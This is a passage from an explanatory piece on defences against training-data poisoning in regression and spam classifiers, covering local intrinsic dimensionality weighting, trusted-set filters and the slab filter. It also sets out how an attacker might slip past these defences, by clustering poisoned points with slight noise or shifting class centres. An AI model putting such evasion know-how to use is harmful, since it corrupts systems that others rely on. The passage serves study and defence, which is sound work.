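A poisoned point inside the retained subspace may still differ from the points immediately around it. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) looks for such differences using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it in a plane, and multiplies it by 2ᵐ in m dimensions. The growth rate therefore gives the dimension of the data near that point, which can be far lower than the ambient dimension.

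To estimate LID, the defender finds the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours in a sample of the data and calculates

LID = −k / [ln(r₁/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ)].

A point whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.69. A point some way from the data, with neighbours at 10, 11, 12 and 13, has an LID of 7.85, because the number of neighbours rises suddenly once the radius reaches the data. The defender then divides the average LID of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID. If the isolated point's neighbours all have an LID of 1.69, its ratio is 0.22, whereas a typical clean point has a ratio near 1.

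Weerasinghe and colleagues use this ratio to give each point a weight between 0 and 1 in the regression, so suspicious points count for less without being deleted. Their main version needs no information about the attack. Against previously published attacks, it lowered the mean squared error by 76% in the best case, compared with undefended ridge regression. On real data, the ratios of clean and poisoned points overlapped somewhat.

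The attacks on Enron suggest a weakness in the ratio. If the attacker puts more than k poisoned points close together, each one's k nearest neighbours are also poisoned. The ratio then compares poisoned points only with one another, so it tends to be near 1 wherever the cluster is. The attacker has to add a little noise to avoid exact copies, since a distance of zero makes the estimated LID zero. This is an inference from the formula, not a tested attack. Flipped labels don't change LID if the defender calculates it from the features alone.

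With trusted data, poisoned points would no longer look normal just because they cluster together. Koh and colleagues describe a filter by Paudice and colleagues that measures distances only to points in a trusted set. But this filter can also reject unusual clean points if the trusted set is small, and it can't catch a poisoned point that lies among the trusted ones.

### Using the labels to find false ones

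A filter that uses labels can catch some points whose features look normal. The slab filter, for example, measures how far an email with a flipped label lies from the centre of its false class, along the line between the two class centres. This distance stands out more when the classes are well separated. Figures from Suya and colleagues give only a rough idea of the effect, because they were measured along the classifier's weights instead of that line. Among handwritten 1s and 7s, an average image with a flipped label lies 6.25 standard deviations from the centre of its false class, so a filter can easily find it. In the Enron emails the distance is only 1.18 standard deviations, well within the normal range for a genuine member of that class.

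An attacker with enough poisoned points can also rotate the line between the class centres, which the slab filter relies on. Koh and colleagues tested this on the 1s and 7s by adding 30% poison. The error rose by 1.1 percentage points when they designed the attack around the original class centres, and by 7.5 when they kept updating the filter as the poisoned points moved the centres.
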